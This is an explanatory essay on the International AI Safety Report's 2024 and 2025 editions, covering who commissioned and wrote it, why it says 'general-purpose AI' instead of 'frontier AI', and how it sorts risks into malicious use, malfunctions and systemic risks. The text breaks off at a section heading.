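# The wording of the International AI Safety Report, 2024–2025: "general-purpose AI", three kinds of risk, and expert disagreement

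## Who commissioned the report, who wrote it, and what they were arguing about

The International AI Safety Report periodically reviews scientific research on what the most capable AI systems can do, what harm they might cause, and what technical methods there are for reducing it. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a Turing Award winner, chairs it. The UK government commissioned the work in November 2023 and supplies the secretariat. An international panel comments on the drafts. Its members come from 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and, since the second round, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). An interim edition came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and a second in February 2026.

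The summit that commissioned the report used the term "frontier AI", meaning models that do a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. Bengio's team wrote about "general-purpose AI" instead. They sorted the dangers into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and recorded expert disagreements in the text. Some readers thought the urgent problem was discrimination by software already on sale, others thought it was human extinction, and some in each group thought the wording was wrong.

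### The commission and the editions

The UK government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. On the second day, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that the countries present had agreed to support a "State of AI Science" report and that Bengio would chair it. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) credited the idea to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research.

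The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report* (2023), a short statement that the summit's chair issued the same day, sets out the terms of the commission. Bengio and his colleagues were to summarise existing research on the risks and capabilities of frontier AI, within a "narrowly defined scope", and to produce no new material. They were to make no policy or regulatory recommendations and to publish before the next summit, about six months away.

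Bengio (2024), in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, wrote that the document "takes a broad view on AI safety", from biased and toxic output through disinformation and economic disruption to loss of control. This is compatible with the commission, which limited the kind of AI the report covered but left open how wide a range of harms to include. Bengio's team chose to include a wide range.

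The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), known as the Interim Report, came first. The UK government released it on 17 May 2024, the week before the AI Seoul Summit, with a press release titled *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight*. The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), or 2025 Report, followed on 29 January 2025, ahead of the AI Action Summit in Paris.

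| | Interim Report | 2025 Report |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | 17 May 2024 | 29 January 2025 |
| Contributing experts | 75 | 96 |
| Advisory panel | 32 members: 30 countries, EU, UN | 33 members: 30 countries, EU, UN, OECD |
| Writers, with the lead writer | 16 | 29 |
| Senior advisers | 26 | 32 |
| Companies among the named reviewers | none | 14 |

The full edition stopped taking new evidence on 5 December 2024. Later that month, before the report was published, OpenAI released test results for a model called o3 that were far better than any earlier model's on several hard benchmarks. Bengio discussed these results in a separate Chair's note, in which he counted himself among the experts who had thought one of them out of reach. In October 2025 the International AI Safety Report (2025) introduced shorter "Key Updates", on the ground that the field was moving too quickly for one report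 a year. The second full edition, the 2026 Report, appeared on 3 February 2026. More than 100 experts worked on it, according to the International AI Safety Report (2026).

### Who decides what the text says

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a set of rules dated 1 February 2024, established the division of labour. The Chair, Bengio, has ultimate responsibility. He appoints the writers and senior advisers and has the final decision on scope and content, "including wording in the final version". Formally, then, he chose each term, whoever first proposed it.

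The writing group drafts the report. Most of its members work at universities, research institutes and non-profit organisations, and Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center was lead writer of both editions. The senior advisers, mostly established professors, give the writers direction and comments. Governments and international bodies nominated the members of the Expert Advisory Panel, which discusses the scope at the start, meets at least twice for each report and comments on drafts. The panel does not write any of the text, but a member who still objects at the end can have the objection noted in the published report.

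Descriptions of the project are often unclear about who chose the experts. Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), the announcement from Bengio's institute, described all 96 as nominees of governments and international bodies. Governments nominated only the 33 members of the panel, and Bengio appointed the writers and senior advisers. The 30 states agreed that the report should exist and sent someone to comment on it, but that does not mean they approved the text. Both editions also include a disclaimer that the text does not represent the views of the Chair, any individual contributor or any supporting government.

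On 1 February 2024 the UK government's *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report* again named the IPCC as a model. The comparison is useful mainly for showing how much less control governments have over the AI report. They approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, but under Bengio's rules no government can strike out a sentence. If the panel cannot agree, the Chair decides.

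The contributors state that the experts who wrote the report "collectively had full discretion over its content", and Bengio wrote in both forewords that he had made a point of getting the UK government's agreement to this. But the UK commissioned the work, holds the Crown copyright and staffs the secretariat, which sits in its AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) and works with staff from Mila. The secretariat collates the panel's comments, coordinates the resulting edits, and advises the Chair on making the text suitable for a policy audience. Several panel members are serving officials, including Saif Khan of the US Department of Commerce and Juha Heikkilä of the European Commission. These arrangements put civil servants close to the drafting without giving them control of it, and the rules could not stop a writer from anticipating what an official would dislike.

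The other limit is the ban on policy recommendations, which the summit imposed and the February 2024 rules repeated. The writers may describe a method for testing models or a technique for making them refuse dangerous requests, but they may not tell a government to require either. The ban is hard to follow. In the conclusion of the Interim Report, the contributors wrote that the precautionary principle implies "an urgent need to broker consensus" and to put resources into addressing the risks, which amounts to a very general recommendation. The ban also makes wording matter more, because readers have no proposed laws to show how serious a danger is and must rely on the category the writers placed it in and the adjectives they used.

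### Who saw the drafts

For the Interim Report, Bengio took input only from the writers, the senior advisers, the panel and a few outside experts on particular sections. He wrote in his closing note that he had "intentionally excluded input from private sector representatives to avoid conflicts of interest", though Japan's nominee to the panel, Hiroaki Kitano, was the chief technology officer of Sony. A few British organisations did comment, including the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, and the Centre for the Governance of AI.

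In the same note, Bengio wrote that he was reversing the policy because companies had driven most of the recent advances and did much of the research on assessing risk. He called for evidence from them and from civil society for the next edition. The 2025 Report accordingly names 19 reviewers from civil society and 14 from industry. The industry list includes Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, IBM, Hugging Face and the Chinese developer Zhipu, but not OpenAI. The civil-society list includes the Royal Society, RAND, the Mozilla Foundation and SaferAI.

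The UK government distributed the report from a page titled *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), which states that neither industry nor government had influence over the content, and that the Chair and writers considered all feedback and included it where needed. Taken literally, these claims conflict, because feedback that writers include influences the content. The page probably means that no reviewer had a vote. The contributors did not publish the reviewers' comments alongside the report, so outsiders cannot trace a particular change of wording to a particular company.

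### The quarrel of 2023

The people Bengio gathered had spent the previous months taking part in a public argument about AI, or watching it. In March 2023 Elon Musk and many people working in the field signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the development of the most powerful systems. Some critics thought the letter exaggerated what AI could do, and others thought a pause was too little. The sharper and longer-lasting disagreement was about which harms deserved attention first.

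On 31 March 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell answered the letter in a joint statement. The letter had cited their 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models in its support. They wrote that the harms from "so-called AI" are "real and present" and follow from what people and corporations do when they deploy automated systems. They named the exploitation of workers, the taking of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They argued that talk of future digital minds drew attention away from these harms, and that regulators should concentrate on transparency and accountability.

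Two months later, on 30 May 2023, the other side published its own statement. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released a single sentence, reproduced in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Bengio signed, as did the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Many readers were suspicious because some of the signatories were executives building the systems in question, and the Los Angeles Times asked in the headline of *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) whether the warning was a marketing ploy.

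The first group can be called present-harm critics and the second catastrophic-risk critics, though many people hold both concerns. Their claims are compatible, since biased hiring software can do harm now and a later system can still threaten everyone. The two sides disagreed partly about evidence. Present-harm critics could point to identifiable victims, while the case for extinction risk rested on arguments about systems that nobody had built. Catastrophic-risk critics usually replied that waiting for victims is a poor policy when the event can happen only once. The two sides also disagreed about blame, because a warning about what AI might do can make it harder to see what a company is already doing with it.

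The two sides were also competing for attention, and each believed the other was getting it. The organisers of the May statement wrote in their preamble that "it can be difficult to voice concerns about some of AI's most severe risks" (quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, 2023). Present-harm critics saw newspapers full of stories about those same risks.

At Bletchley, Sunak tried to cover the whole range of risks, listing social harms such as bias and misinformation, then misuse by bad actors, then losing control of AI completely. The February 2024 rules formally required the experts to represent "a breadth of views" and the text to set out where and why they disagreed. This requirement is the stated reason for the mixture of contributors. The same facts would also fit an aim of preventing either side from disowning the report, but neither the rules nor the commission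 mentions that aim.

The writers and advisers also included people known for work on harms that AI already causes. Deborah Raji wrote for both editions, first while at Mozilla and then at the University of California, Berkeley. She had become known for audits showing that commercial face-analysis software performed worst on darker-skinned women. Emma Strubell of Carnegie Mellon University, who had measured the energy cost of training language models, joined the writers for the 2025 Report. Alondra Nelson of the Institute for Advanced Study, a senior adviser to both editions, had led the work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights at the White House.

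On the other side of the argument, Mantas Mazeika of the University of Illinois, a writer on both editions, had co-authored a 2023 survey of catastrophic AI risks with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, a senior adviser to both editions, had signed the March letter and the May statement. Hinton, of the University of Toronto, became a senior adviser for the 2025 Report.

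Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University fit neither description well. Their book *AI Snake Oil* criticizes inflated claims about AI, and they doubt forecasts of extinction as much as products marketed as able to predict crime. Narayanan advised on both editions, and Kapoor wrote for the second. Others came from fields where the dispute was hardly an issue: the economists Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas of the International Monetary Fund and Daron Acemoglu of MIT, the computer security researcher Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich, and John McDermid of the University of York, who specializes in the safety of engineered systems.

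Bengio was not a neutral Chair. He had signed both the March letter and the May statement, and the rules gave him the last word on every sentence. But he had appointed people who had publicly rejected his priorities, and they put their names to the report, which they would have had little reason to do if it had argued only his side. In the UK government's press release for the Interim Report, Marietje Schaake of Stanford University, a senior adviser and former member of the European Parliament, asked public leaders both to reduce "present day harms such as bias, disinformation and national security risks" and to prepare for more powerful systems.

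## Why the report says "general-purpose AI" and not "frontier AI"

When the UK government commissioned Bengio's report in November 2023, its subject was "frontier AI". Six months later, the Interim Report used "advanced AI" in its title but limited its scope to "general-purpose AI". That term is much broader than "frontier AI", since many models can do a variety of tasks and only a few are at the frontier. But the Interim Report concentrated on the most capable general-purpose systems, so its subject remained close to the original one.

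### From "frontier" to "advanced" to "general-purpose"

The full title of the UK government's commissioning statement, *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), included "frontier AI". The UK government recorded in the summit chair's statement that every country attending had welcomed the plan in those terms. Mila, the institute Bengio founded, announced in *Yoshua Bengio commissioned by the UK* that he would chair a report on frontier AI.

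The title no longer included "frontier AI" by 1 February 2024, when the UK government published the project's rules under the heading "International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety". This was well before Bengio's team published any text that showed readers the new scope. In its May 2024 press release, the UK government mentioned the older name, "State of Science report", but left out the words "frontier AI" that had gone with it.

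Both reports describe their commission in the new terms. The Interim Report's introduction says the nations at Bletchley agreed to support an "International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety", while the 2025 Report's introduction says they agreed to support an "International AI Safety Report". Neither introduction mentions that the subject once had another name.

The titles grew broader, from "frontier AI" to "advanced AI" to "AI", while the systems under study stayed much the same. Neither glossary has an entry for "advanced AI". The term evidently means something wider than general-purpose AI, because both introductions warn that the reports do not cover the risks from "all types of advanced AI".

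### What each definition covers

Before the summit, the UK government defined frontier AI as "highly capable general-purpose AI models that can perform a wide variety ..." and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. *Future Risks of Frontier AI* (2023), by the government team Technology & Science Insights and Foresight, quotes this definition and adds that in October 2023 it mainly meant very large neural networks built as transformers, the design behind today's chatbots. The government's discussion paper for the summit, *Frontier AI capabilities and risks*, uses the same definition. The law firm Wiggin's summary of that paper, *UK Department of Science, Innovation & Technology publishes papers on frontier AI* (2023), gives ChatGPT, Claude and Bard as examples of frontier AI and a chess program as an example of narrow AI, which does one task or a few similar ones.

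The UK's definition of frontier AI already included the term "general-purpose AI". Bengio's team kept the term and moved the condition about matching the best models elsewhere in the text.

The countries at Bletchley had signed a slightly wider definition. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) also counts as frontier AI "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm", provided that it too matches the most advanced models. A program that only designed poisons might have qualified. The Interim Report's glossary credits its definition of frontier AI to the summit but leaves this clause out.

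The report could also have used "foundation model", a term researchers at Stanford University introduced in 2021 for a model that is trained on a very large body of data and can be adapted to many uses. Rishi Bommasani and Percy Liang, who led that work, both contributed to the report, Bommasani as a writer and Liang as a senior adviser. But the report lists "foundation model" in its glossary and calls its subject "general-purpose AI". "Foundation model" describes how developers make a model and what others build on it, while "general-purpose" describes what the model can do.

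The European Parliament used "foundation model" in its 2023 draft of the EU AI Act, but the final law uses "general-purpose AI model". Article 3 defines this as a model that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of other products. Models still used only for research or prototyping do not count. The Act thus also starts with a broad category, then singles out models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the most advanced ones, whose developers may have to meet extra duties.

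Both editions distinguish a model, which they call the "engine", from a system, the finished product built around it. GPT-4 is a model and the ChatGPT app is a system. Adapting a model can mean fine-tuning it (training it further on a smaller set of data), prompting it in particular ways, or connecting it to other software.

| Term and source | What qualifies | Must it match the best models? |
|---|---|---|
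| Frontier AI, Technology & Science Insights and Foresight | General-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks | Yes |
| The "frontier", Bletchley Declaration | The same, plus specific narrow AI that could cause harm | Yes |
| Foundation model, Interim Report | Models trained on very large amounts of data and adaptable to a wide range of tasks | No |
| General-purpose AI model, EU AI Act | Models of significant generality that can do a wide range of distinct tasks and go into many products | No, but the strongest may carry extra duties |
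| General-purpose AI model, Interim Report | Models that can perform, or that developers can adapt to perform, a wide variety of tasks | No |
| General-purpose AI model, 2025 Report | The same, including models later adapted mainly to a narrower set of tasks | No |
| General-purpose AI system, Interim Report | Systems built on a general-purpose model, or on a specialised model derived from one | No |
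| General-purpose AI system, 2025 Report | Systems built on a general-purpose model | No |

The 2024 and 2025 editions define a general-purpose AI system differently, but both definitions include products built on a specialised version of a general-purpose model. The 2024 definition had to mention specialised versions separately to include these products. In the 2025 edition, a specialised version is still a general-purpose model, so products built on it count without a special rule.

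None of the report's definitions specifies how many tasks count as "a wide variety". The report gives examples and leaves the boundary to judgment. A system that does "a few very similar tasks" is narrow, while a chatbot that will attempt almost anything is general. A program that transcribes speech, translates it and labels the speaker's mood falls somewhere in between. The preamble to the EU AI Act offers a rough measure, under which a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data without human labels, should count as general.

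The 2025 Report also defines "general-purpose AI" in two ways that do not quite agree. In its introduction, AI that does a wide range of distinct tasks within a single field, such as structural biology, is general-purpose. In its glossary, the term means systems "designed to perform a wide range of tasks across various domains", which would exclude a model confined to biology. The Interim Report avoided this conflict because its glossary had no entry for the term.

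### The capability floor and five test cases

Both editions define general-purpose AI broadly but concentrate on systems "at least as capable as" the leading general-purpose AI of the day. The Interim Report gives GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra as examples, and the 2025 Report gives GPT-4o, AlphaFold 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Future systems that might be more capable are also in scope.

Together, the broad definition and this floor match the UK government's definition of frontier AI almost word for word. Similarly, in the 2025 Report's glossary, "frontier AI can be thought of as particularly capable general-purpose AI". By its own definitions, then, the report is mostly about frontier AI.

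The two conditions are easier to tell apart when applied to particular products.

| Case | General-purpose? (2025 definition) | Above the capability floor? | Frontier AI? (UK definition) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | Yes, a named example | Yes |
| AlphaFold 3 | Yes, within one field | Yes, a named example | Doubtful |
| A small open chat model | Yes | No | No |
| A chatbot fine-tuned for one job | Yes | Depends on the underlying model | Doubtful |
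| A CV-screening classifier trained only for that | No | Does not arise | No |

OpenAI's GPT-4o converses, writes programs and interprets pictures, and the writers name it, so they clearly mean to include it. Read literally, though, "at least as capable as" the most advanced model would include only the best model at any moment. By the end of 2024 OpenAI had already released o1, which the writers list among the most powerful language models in the same introduction. The phrase must therefore mean roughly "in the leading group".

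AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins and of the molecules they bind to. It cannot hold a conversation or write a program. The report counts it as general-purpose because it handles many distinct problems within molecular biology, though a European regulator applying the phrase "significant generality" could easily decide otherwise. Its place above the report's capability floor is harder to explain. No scale exists on which AlphaFold 3 is as capable as GPT-4o, so the report must be comparing it with other biological models. The Interim Report had named AlphaFold 3 as a type of general-purpose AI, but its three examples for the floor were all chat models. The change matters for the report's coverage because tools like AlphaFold 3 bear on the risk of biological weapons. The Bletchley clause about dangerous narrow AI could have covered such tools. Bengio's team had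 dropped that clause, but reading "general-purpose" broadly had the same effect.

The eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 is a small open chat model that Meta released in July 2024 for anyone to download, and it runs on a good home computer. It answers questions, summarises documents and writes simple code, so it is plainly general-purpose, but it is less capable than GPT-4o and so falls outside the report's stated focus. Yet many of the harms that the report describes as well established require no more capability than this. A fraudster can produce a thousand persuasive emails with last year's model. The report also devotes a section to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and warns that a developer cannot recall the copies once they are out. Sooner or later, all those copies will fall below the report's capability threshold, but they will still be able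 to cause harm.

In practice, the report uses the floor to show where its emphasis lies, not to exclude evidence. It could hardly do so, because researchers need months to study a model, and a better one is usually on sale by the time they publish.

Suppose a bank fine-tunes GPT-4o to answer only questions about mortgages. Under either edition's wording, the product still counts as general-purpose AI, with good reason, because biases and security flaws in the underlying model can carry over into the bank's version. But the Interim Report also notes that limiting a system to a specific use can reduce the risks from unforeseen failures and malicious use. The category therefore includes products whose makers have removed some of the risk. Whether the mortgage bot meets the category's minimum requirements depends on whether one measures the underlying model or the service customers can reach,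 and neither edition settles which to measure.

The last case is a classifier, a program that a company has trained on its past hiring decisions to sort CVs into those worth an interview and those not. This is narrow AI and out of scope. If the company instead asks GPT-4o to read the CVs, the product is a general-purpose AI system and in scope. A rejected applicant could suffer the same discrimination either way. The Interim Report lists biased hiring among the harms of narrow AI, and job recruitment among the settings where bias in general-purpose AI can do harm. Critics concerned with present harms later objected to what this scope leaves out.

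### The reasons the writers gave

The Interim Report gives three reasons for its focus: the time for writing was limited, advanced general-purpose AI was progressing quickly, and researchers had studied and understood its risks less. The 2025 Report drops the first reason and keeps the other two. Its executive summary adds that technology companies had widely deployed this type of AI for consumers and businesses.

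The team was short of time in 2024, which may have led them to start with general-purpose AI, but they kept to it for some other reason. For the full edition, Bengio had until December 2024 and nearly twice as many writers, and the scope did not widen. The 2025 introduction states that nobody had yet decided the scope of future reports.

The other two reasons are about usefulness. Governments had dealt with credit scoring and medical software for years and had regulators for both. Chatbots that could also write software and explain chemistry had reached the public only at the end of 2022, so officials were more likely to lack the summary of evidence they needed on them. The report gave a separate justification for leaving out autonomous weapons and other military uses of narrow AI, which was that other forums already covered them.

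Bengio defended the restriction in his closing note to the Interim Report. He wrote that he was "confident that this was the right decision", but conceded that the variety of AI models and systems makes it hard to define any subgroup cleanly. He promised that the next edition would explain in more detail which types were in and out of scope. The 2025 report has a longer explanation, including the rule about adapted models and the point that a general-purpose model may handle only one kind of data, such as text, but it also contains the glossary entry that contradicts the introduction.

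Bengio said little about how the decision was made. In his foreword, he thanked the Expert Advisory Panel for "initially shaping the report's scope" before it commented on the full draft. Government nominees on the panel therefore had some part in setting the scope, as the project's rules intended, but he did not say what any of them had asked for.

These are all reasons for leaving out narrow AI, but they would apply equally to a report on frontier AI, which also excludes it. Neither Bengio nor the writers explain in the introductions, his forewords or his closing note why they dropped the summit's word, "frontier". The published text includes no participant's account of that decision, so any statement about the motive is inference.

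The published record does not rule out either of two explanations for the choice of "general-purpose AI". The simpler one is that the writers took the descriptive half of the UK's definition because they could say what it meant, and treated the other half, about who was ahead, as a matter of emphasis. The other is that they wanted a term that neither present-harm critics nor catastrophic-risk critics could reject. The broad category made it natural to discuss deepfakes and biased chatbots, and the capability floor kept attention on the systems that worried people like Hinton. But the term was a poor compromise, because present-harm critics had built much of their case on narrow systems in hiring, policing and welfare, which "general-purpose" excludes just as "frontier" did. The commission had also already left Bengio free to include present harms under the word "frontier".

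### The case for each word

The case for "frontier" is that the newest models are the least understood. The countries at Bletchley worried most about them because, in the Declaration's words, their capabilities "are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict". Millions of people have used an older model and many researchers have looked for its faults, while a more capable new one has had only a few months of testing inside a company. If that gap is what makes AI dangerous, a report should use a term that singles out the most capable models, as "frontier" does.

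The word "frontier" also indicates which companies are responsible. Shortly before the summit, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), a UK government unit, wrote that it expected "a small handful of companies" to finish training models in the first half of 2024 that could go well beyond the best of 2023. A government can invite a handful of companies to a meeting or inspect them, but no regulator could watch the millions of developers and users of general-purpose AI in the broad sense.

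Much of the appeal of "frontier" also counts against it in a scientific review. In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI named their joint industry body the Frontier Model Forum. The word praises a product, so companies have good reason to want the label. The Taskforce's phrase "That frontier is moving very fast" also suggests a race, and readers may conclude that the main question is who will win. The 2025 International AI Safety Report states that a few Western countries and China do most of the research and development. For most of the 30 countries on the panel, "frontier AI" means products made by foreign companies, while general-purpose AI is something their own schools and hospitals use.

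A model can also stop being "frontier AI" without changing. GPT-4 was at the frontier in November 2023, but several models had overtaken it by December 2024. It had become no safer, and people still used it. A model remains "general-purpose AI" as long as it can do the same things.

The 2025 Report makes a stronger argument for "general-purpose" when it discusses why risk management is hard. The same system may give medical advice, search computer code for weaknesses and produce photographs. Its developers cannot list every use in advance, so they cannot test for every use. Makers of brakes or chess software do not have this problem. The difficulty comes from the system's breadth, which "general-purpose" describes, whereas "frontier" means only that a model is ahead of others.

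The term had a practical advantage for officials in the EU, whose AI Act also uses it. The European Parliament adopted the Act in March 2024, two months before the Interim Report came out, and six of the panel's 30 countries are EU members. An official in Dublin or Madrid could look up the evidence on general-purpose AI and the legal duties that apply to it under the same term. It is unknown whether this influenced Bengio's team. The UK had also used the phrase, so they need not have taken it from the EU.

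The shared wording can also mislead, because the report and the EU AI Act define "general-purpose" differently. AlphaFold 3, for example, might qualify under the report's definition but not under the Act's. The report's minimum standard for general-purpose AI also differs from the Act's threshold for high-impact capabilities, which the Act presumes a model has if its training used more than a set amount of computation. The mismatch is worse for "systemic risk". In the Act it means large-scale risk specific to the most capable models, while in the report it covers effects of widespread deployment, such as lost jobs. The report's 2025 glossary includes a warning about this difference.

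"General-purpose AI" also sounds like "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, the usual name for a possible future system that equals or surpasses people at almost all mental work. Both editions include a paragraph in the introduction to prevent this confusion. The Interim Report calls general-purpose AI "a much weaker concept".

"General-purpose AI" also sets no minimum level of capability, as "frontier AI" does, and this is the more serious loss. From the executive summary onward, the 2025 Report uses the term for claims of very different reach. It says that general-purpose AI systems frequently display biases about race and gender, which is true of small and large models. It also says that "a general-purpose AI system" sometimes did better than human experts with internet access at producing plans for biological weapons, a finding that came from tests of one of the strongest models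 at the time. The reader has to work out from context whether a sentence concerns every chatbot or only the two or three best. Keeping "frontier" for claims about the strongest models would have marked the difference, and the report's glossary already defined the term.

Others kept using "frontier" for the whole subject. On the web page for the Interim Report, UK officials praised the work for building an understanding of "frontier AI risks" and then explained that it covered general-purpose AI. *DSIT releases the interim International Scientific Report*, a summary from the British technology trade association techUK, called the report a synthesis of knowledge about "frontier AI risks" and a few lines later quoted its definition of a general-purpose model. In a joint foreword to the 2025 Report, Clara Chappaz, then France's minister for AI, and Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary,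 wrote that understanding of "frontier AI systems" had improved. Their term was accurate, given the report's capability floor, although the report's writers had stopped using it for their subject. Lawmakers in California and New York later adopted the word too.

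## How the report sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks

The International AI Safety Report groups the risks of general-purpose AI by how the harm comes about, rather than by how severe it is or whether people have already suffered it. Malicious use means that somebody causes harm on purpose with the help of AI. A malfunction means that a system causes harm although nobody using it intended any. Systemic risks come from large numbers of people and firms adopting the technology, so they can arise even if every system works properly and every user means well.

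### Sorting by cause

The executive summaries of both editions name the three categories in one sentence and go straight on to the entries, so readers have to infer the sorting rule from short definitions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is more explicit. It presents the categories as a way to analyse "different mechanisms of harm", and states that the list is not exhaustive and that one risk may fall into several categories.

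The rule is useful because harms with different causes need different remedies. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a scheme for people who audit AI systems, separates intentional attacks from unintentional failures because "threat modeling and quality assurance are different disciplines". A bank guarding against voice-cloning fraud has to anticipate how fraudsters will change their methods once it blocks the old ones. A software company whose chatbot invents court cases has no opponent and instead has to find out when the errors occur and reduce them. Neither kind of work helps a translator who loses customers because the software translates well.

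*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses a similar scheme of misuse, misalignment and systemic risks, also meant to find where someone could intervene. But it sorts risks by who or what is primarily responsible for the harm, while the International AI Safety Report leaves responsibility open. A malfunction in the report's sense may be the fault of a developer who released a product too early or a seller who exaggerated what it could do.

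The 2025 Report sorts risks by cause and points out that, as a result, every category contains some risks that "have already materialised" and others that might do so within a few years. Malicious use includes frauds in which criminals persuaded bank executives to transfer millions, and biological attacks, which the Report says would still take substantial extra resources and expertise. Malfunctions include the non-existent precedents that lawyers have cited in legal briefs, and loss of control, for which the systems of the time lacked the capabilities. Under systemic risks, the Report cites a study that attributed a 5.2% drop in writers' monthly earnings on an online labour market to ChatGPT, four months after its release. It also discusses the controversial claim that automation could eventually leave little work for people to do.

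The same edition also sorts the risks by strength of evidence. Its key findings, two pages near the front, separate harms that are "already well established", such as scams, biased output and privacy violations, from risks for which evidence is "gradually emerging", such as hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. The risk chapter groups risks by cause instead, so readers have to go through each entry to find out how well researchers have documented the harm.

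The Interim Report defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, but the writers did not rank the entries by risk. They included some malicious uses despite evidence that these "may currently not be serious risks at all", because they wanted a comprehensive overview. People later disagreed about whether readers would assume that neighbouring entries were equally dangerous.

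### The entries in 2024 and 2025

Each edition has thirteen entries, and they come in the same order.

| Category | Interim Report, May 2024 | 2025 Report, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Harm to individuals through fake content | Harm to individuals through fake content |
| Malicious use | Disinformation and manipulation of public opinion | Manipulation of public opinion |
| Malicious use | Cyber offence | Cyber offence |
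| Malicious use | Dual use science risks | Biological and chemical attacks |
| Malfunctions | Risks from product functionality issues | Reliability issues |
| Malfunctions | Risks from bias and underrepresentation | Bias |
| Malfunctions | Loss of control | Loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Labour market risks | Labour market risks |
| Systemic risks | Global AI divide | Global AI R&D divide |
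| Systemic risks | Market concentration risks and single points of failure | Market concentration and single points of failure |
| Systemic risks | Risks to the environment | Risks to the environment |
| Systemic risks | Risks to privacy | Risks to privacy |
| Systemic risks | Copyright infringement | Risks of copyright infringement |
| Outside the categories, in the same chapter | Cross-cutting risk factors, technical and societal | Impact of open-weight models on AI risks |

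"Dual use science" is research that can serve both peaceful and hostile ends. Most of it is beneficial, whereas the other entries under malicious use named a harm or a hostile act. "Biological and chemical attacks" fits the sorting rule better and also reflects a change in coverage. The 2024 edition covered biology but expressly left out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons because there was too little scientific work to assess. The 2025 edition added chemical weapons and toxins.

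The evidence had also become stronger. The Interim Report found no strong evidence that current systems made biological weapons easier to obtain. By December 2024, the writers could cite tests in which laboratory instructions from OpenAI's o1 model were preferable to instructions written by people with PhDs 80% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-4. They added that the model's instructions often omitted crucial safety details, and that nobody had published a test of how well novices work in a laboratory with such help. The new entry uses the old name only in a closing note, which directs readers to methods for managing risks "related to dual-use science".

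The change from "product functionality issues" to "reliability issues" moved the emphasis from what sellers claim about a system to how the system performs. In the Interim Report, these issues arise when there is confusion or misinformation about what a system can do. Its list of failures, reproduced from earlier work with credit, includes "falsified or overstated capabilities". That entry fitted poorly under malfunctions, because a company lying about its product is not a malfunction of the product. The 2025 edition defines reliability as the ability to perform an intended function consistently, and its table lists invented facts, failures of common sense, and missing or outdated knowledge. It still names users' misconceptions as a main cause of harm, and its summary mentions misleading advertising, but the table no longer has a row for companies' false claims.

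The word "disinformation" also disappeared from a title. The Interim Report defines it as false information generated or spread with the deliberate intent to mislead. "Manipulation" is broader, because a campaign can manipulate voters with true but slanted statements. The studies in both editions tested whether AI could persuade people, whether or not its statements were false, so the shorter title describes them more accurately.

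The new title, "Global AI R&D divide", is narrower than "global AI divide" and limits the entry to research and development. The Interim Report had discussed who develops AI, who can afford to use it, and who does the poorly paid work of labelling data and moderating content. Both editions discuss unequal adoption in the labour market entry, which warns that rich countries may take most of the productivity gains.

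In a larger change, the 2025 Report moved most of the material on "cross-cutting risk factors" to the chapter on risk management, under the title "General challenges for risk management and policymaking". The Interim Report defines these factors as conditions that contribute to "not one but several risks". It lists seven technical ones, including developers' poor understanding of how their models work, the speed with which a faulty product can reach users worldwide, and the growing autonomy of AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with little supervision. The societal factors include competitive pressure to release products before managing the risks. Bengio explained in his foreword that the contributors had restructured the 2025 Report to be more relevant to policymakers, partly by highlighting the challenges they face.

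Moving the discussion of a race between companies from the risk chapter to a later one makes the race look less like a source of danger and more like an obstacle to good management. The 2025 entry on loss of control keeps some of the link to danger, with a warning that intense competition may lower the chance that anyone does enough safety work.

The 2025 report added a section on open-weight models at the end of its risk chapter, and Bengio's foreword lists them among the additional topics. They do not form a fourth category, because publishing a model's weights does not harm anyone by itself. It may make fraud easier, and it may also help outside researchers find faults. The writers report broad agreement that openness should be judged by its "marginal" risk, meaning how much a release adds to or reduces the danger that closed models and other technologies already pose. Openness is therefore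 a cross-cutting risk factor, although the report does not call it one, and it is the only such factor with its own section in the risk chapter.

### Earlier schemes and the evidence of borrowing

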